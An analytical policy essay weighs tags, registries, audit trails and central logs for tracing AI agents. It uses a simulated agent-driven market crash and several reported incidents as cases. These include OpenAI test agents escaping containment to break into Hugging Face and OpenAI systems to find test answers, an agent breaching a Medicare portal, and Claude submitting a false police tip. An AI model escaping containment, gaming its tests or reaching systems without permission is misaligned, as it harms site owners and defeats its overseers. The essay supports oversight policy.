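Records of single decisions are less useful when many agents make the same decision at once. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI trading agents, including their "herding behavior".

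Wang and Saxena tested how such a crash might happen. They gave three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, one shareholding each and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same when shown the text of a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents repeated the decisions the three models had made. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In another test, without any planted news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3%.

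The researchers chose the size of the market, and each agent sold its whole holding in a single order, so the number 400 is not a warning level for real markets. Human investors also believed a hoax when they sold Emulex in 2000. The results on remedies are more useful. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in the 300 runs with a fake headline, but an automatic freeze on orders and a hard limit on losses, both outside the language model, removed the two effects.

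Tags would not have stopped the sales. Each order was valid and came from an identified account, and a broker's credit check would normally let customers sell shares they own. But if tags named the underlying model, a regulator could count in advance how many accounts at different brokers depended on the same one. After a crash, investigators could use the tags to find sellers that relied on the same model, then ask the operators what the agents had read.

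Human approval would be a weak safeguard at this speed. In the simulation, all the agents' orders arrived within one decision cycle. A customer urgently asked to approve a sale would have seconds to decide and might have just read the same headline. Banks are also poorly prepared to stop a faulty model. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked a switch to shut off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

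### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models escaped the environment meant to contain them. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had good records of it. Its staff used an AI model to go through more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of days. But when the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know who had run the agents, or whether they used a model that a company hosted or one that anybody could download.

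Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' first accounts differed on how the agents had got in. Each company had detailed logs, but nobody had yet combined them.

OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A security alert on 19 July started the investigation that led to Hugging Face the next day. Knight Capital's staff also overlooked warning emails before the firm's losses in 2012.

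A tag that identified OpenAI could have shortened the incident, because Hugging Face could have contacted the company by 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. The agents were still active during those three days and were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, so identifying OpenAI sooner might also have limited the damage.

But it is hard to see how the agents' requests would have carried such a tag. Agents that have escaped their test environment cannot be relied on to tag themselves. OpenAI would have had to tag everything leaving its network automatically, including traffic it believed it had blocked. Without the tag, a registry would not have helped, because Hugging Face would have had nothing to look up.

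### The Medicare portal and the police tip

Hugging Face at least knew something had happened, but in two other cases the affected organisations found out only when an AI company told them.

The earlier case took place on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

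| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach after reviewing past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 4 |
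| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have been told | 4 |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, mostly because it started looking late and had billions of training and test runs to search. A tag would have shortened this period only if Services Australia had been checking its own logs for suspicious visits by agents.

For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency, so a legal deadline would have helped more than any identifier. OpenAI then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for a day and a half. A registry of emergency contacts could have saved most of that time. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate, and recommended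 that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit.

In the other case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

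This is the one incident in which disclosure might have prevented harm, had the spam filter missed the tip. A line stating that an AI system had filled in the form would have warned readers. A tag in the request could have let the site set the form aside automatically. Either measure has a drawback on a site like this, because a frightened witness might use an agent to write a tip and would not want it traced to them. The police could have accepted labelled tips and checked them more carefully.

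| Instrument | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A contact at OpenAI, but only with a tag to look up | A faster route for OpenAI's warning | A contact at Anthropic, but only with a tag to look up |
| Tag | Faster attribution, and perhaps less damage at OpenAI | Faster detection if the agency had been checking for agents | The site could have set the tip aside |
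| Audit trail | Both companies had logs but had not joined them | OpenAI found the breach in its own logs | The tip was in the site's records, but nobody had reason to look |
| Disclosure | No effect | No effect | A warning to anyone who read the tip |

No entry in the table would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. That would have required better containment at OpenAI or better security at the sites themselves. The three cases are also a selective sample, because the public knows about them from companies that found and reported the problem. Operators that keep poor logs, or never search them, would have nothing to report.

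### Why the instruments work better in trading

Exchanges deal only with licensed members, which could lose their business if they broke the rules. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, however, ran websites open to strangers.

Orders are also alike in that each names a security, a quantity and usually a price, so a computer can compare one broker's records with another's. An agent's action, however, may be an email, a form or a piece of code, and its significance often depends on the wording. Engineers have started to standardise agents' logs through OpenTelemetry, a shared format for recording what software does. Ren and colleagues point out that its conventions for AI don't cover some facts a financial reviewer needs, such as the intent behind an order.

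A rule that requires records has to define what counts as an event. In trading, the rules can list when an order arrives, moves to another firm, trades or gets cancelled. The Philadelphia tip could count as one event if the log records only the submitted form, or as dozens if it includes every click. A narrow definition would keep the log short but might leave out important actions. For example, if operators had to record only purchases and submitted forms, an agent that broke into a portal just to read its files might leave no entry.

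Synchronised clocks are probably the easiest condition to do without. Most agents' actions are seconds apart, so clocks accurate to within a second would often be enough, and investigators could use a shared trace number to put linked actions in order. Greater accuracy would matter if they had to work out which of several hundred unconnected agents started a sudden rush.

Penalties may be the hardest to replace. The UK's FCA fined banks tens of millions of pounds for faulty records without having to show that the errors had concealed misconduct. Australia has yet to set a comparable deadline for AI developers to report incidents, and OpenAI took four weeks to send its first email. The Australian government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", and wants to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare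 breach* (2026).

All these conditions hold for trading agents, yet investigators still cannot tell from the order record what an agent had read. The conditions let investigators find out who acted and in what sequence, but are much less help in explaining the action.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

Agents have no brokers, but most of them depend on a few kinds of company that could do part of a broker's job.

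| Candidate | What it can see | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompts and outputs of customers who use its hosted models | A request or a whole account | Anyone who runs a downloaded model |
| Cloud company | Who rents its computers and how much they use | The rental | Most of what the agents do, and agents on home or office computers |
| Payment network | The payer, the payee and the amount | A payment above a limit | Any action that involves no payment |
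| Large website, or a company that filters traffic for many sites | Requests to those sites | A request or a user's account | Agents that look like human visitors, and activity elsewhere |

Model providers have the best view of what agents do. The Australian review similarly concluded that developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else. But providers also resemble Knight Capital, which was both the gatekeeper and the source of the faulty orders. In all three incidents, the company that made the model was also running the agent, so a rule that relied on providers to check their customers would have left nobody to check the provider.

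Providers also struggle to tell honest users from dishonest ones. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, and ran it on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the strictest filters. A broker makes fewer mistakes of this kind because it can check an order against a credit limit without judging why the customer placed it.

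Users who run an open-weight model themselves avoid the provider's filters and logs, and can remove any label that the software adds. Hugging Face had a legitimate reason to run a model itself, and so do many other businesses that handle confidential data. A ban on doing so would therefore affect many legitimate users as well as criminals, and would be hard to enforce once people had copies of the weights. These users still need a bank to make a payment and a website that will accept their requests. If they rent computers from a cloud company, it may know who they are, but it usually doesn't know what their agents are doing.

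Payment networks could enforce limits most easily, because a payment has an amount and a payee, but none of the three incidents involved a payment. Large websites can protect themselves, but the Medicare portal and the police site belonged to public bodies with a narrower purpose and fewer means of detecting agents. They would probably have had to rely on a company that filters traffic for many sites, which would give that company considerable power over which agents could use public services. No website can apply its rules for agents to an undeclared agent working in the browser of the agent's owner.

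### What a central record would cost

Suppose a government wanted a CAT for agents. If 100 million agents each took 1,000 logged actions a day, they would produce 100 billion records a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is less than a quarter of the 154 trillion events that the CAT took in during 2024. At the CAT's central rate of about $1.60 per million records, based on its first budget for 2025, the database would cost:

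36.5 million × $1.61 = about $59 million a year

This comes to 59 cents per agent, not counting what operators would spend preparing their records. In share trading, the SEC estimated the whole industry's annual cost at almost seven times that budget. At the same ratio, the agents' operators would pay about $400 million a year.

Even that figure is probably far too low, because the CAT's rate applies to short records in a fixed format. Suppose an order record takes up 500 bytes, while an entry in an agent's log takes up 50,000 because it includes the web page the agent read. The agents' records would then need 100 times as much space as the same number of orders, or about 1.8 million terabytes a year.

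Searching the log entries would add to the cost. A simple rule can find every cancelled order over 10,000 shares, but not every false statement to the police. Hugging Face needed a language model to make sense of 17,000 events. If a model could assess an agent's log entry for one hundredth of a cent, assessing all 36.5 trillion would cost $3.65 billion. With the database and the operators' reporting, the total would be about $41 per agent a year. A business might pay that for an agent that negotiates contracts, but few people would pay it for one that checks train times.

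The authority could reduce the cost by sampling the records or limiting them to risky activities. It would also have to decide what counts as one agent, since a single task may involve dozens of short-lived copies.

### Central logs and operators' logs

Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. The SEC has had to drop customers' names and addresses from the CAT, which covers only trading. A central log of agents' work would contain messages, medical questions and job applications. Replacing each name with a code would protect people much less than it does in the CAT, because the text may identify them. For example, a request to move a clinic appointment because it clashes with an interview at a named company reveals a lot about the person who made it.

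The main alternative is for operators to keep the logs and disclose them when a court or an authority makes a legal request. A thief who broke into one operator's systems would then get only that operator's records, and officials could not browse everyone's records. Investigators already get the names behind the CAT's customer codes in roughly this way, by asking the broker. But in trading they can first use the central record to find out which broker to ask.

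Without such a record, legal requests would have achieved little in the three incidents. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not which operator to ask. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police did not know there was anything to ask about.

The operators' own searches were more effective. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found several tests in which Claude models had access to the open internet by mistake and acted on real systems. Anthropic notified those affected. A company can therefore search a huge collection of logs without handing it to the government. The drawback is that the company also decides when to search, what to look for and whom to tell, unless the law specifies this.

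The privacy risk depends on whom the agents work for. All three incidents arose from the companies' own testing or internal use, and logs of that work should contain little about customers. Requiring companies to search those logs regularly and report their findings by a deadline would therefore intrude on few people. The same requirement would be much more intrusive for agents that work for the public, because companies would have to search their customers' private requests.

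Operators may also have reason to alter or lose records that would make them liable. Ren and colleagues rank evidence from an exchange or broker above a firm's internal records, and those above the agent's own account. By that standard, an operator's log is more reliable when an investigator can compare it with the records of the website the agent used, or with receipts an independent party issued at the time.

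Operators' logs are least useful for detecting problems that no single operator can see. If 400 agents at 50 companies sell the same share after reading the same headline, each company sees eight ordinary sales. In share trading, a regulator can add them up from the order records. Outside finance, nobody could do this unless operators sent a central body regular counts of their agents' actions, such as complaints filed or bookings cancelled in an hour. These counts would reveal a sudden surge without exposing what people had asked for, although the central body would have to withhold very small numbers that might identify one person.
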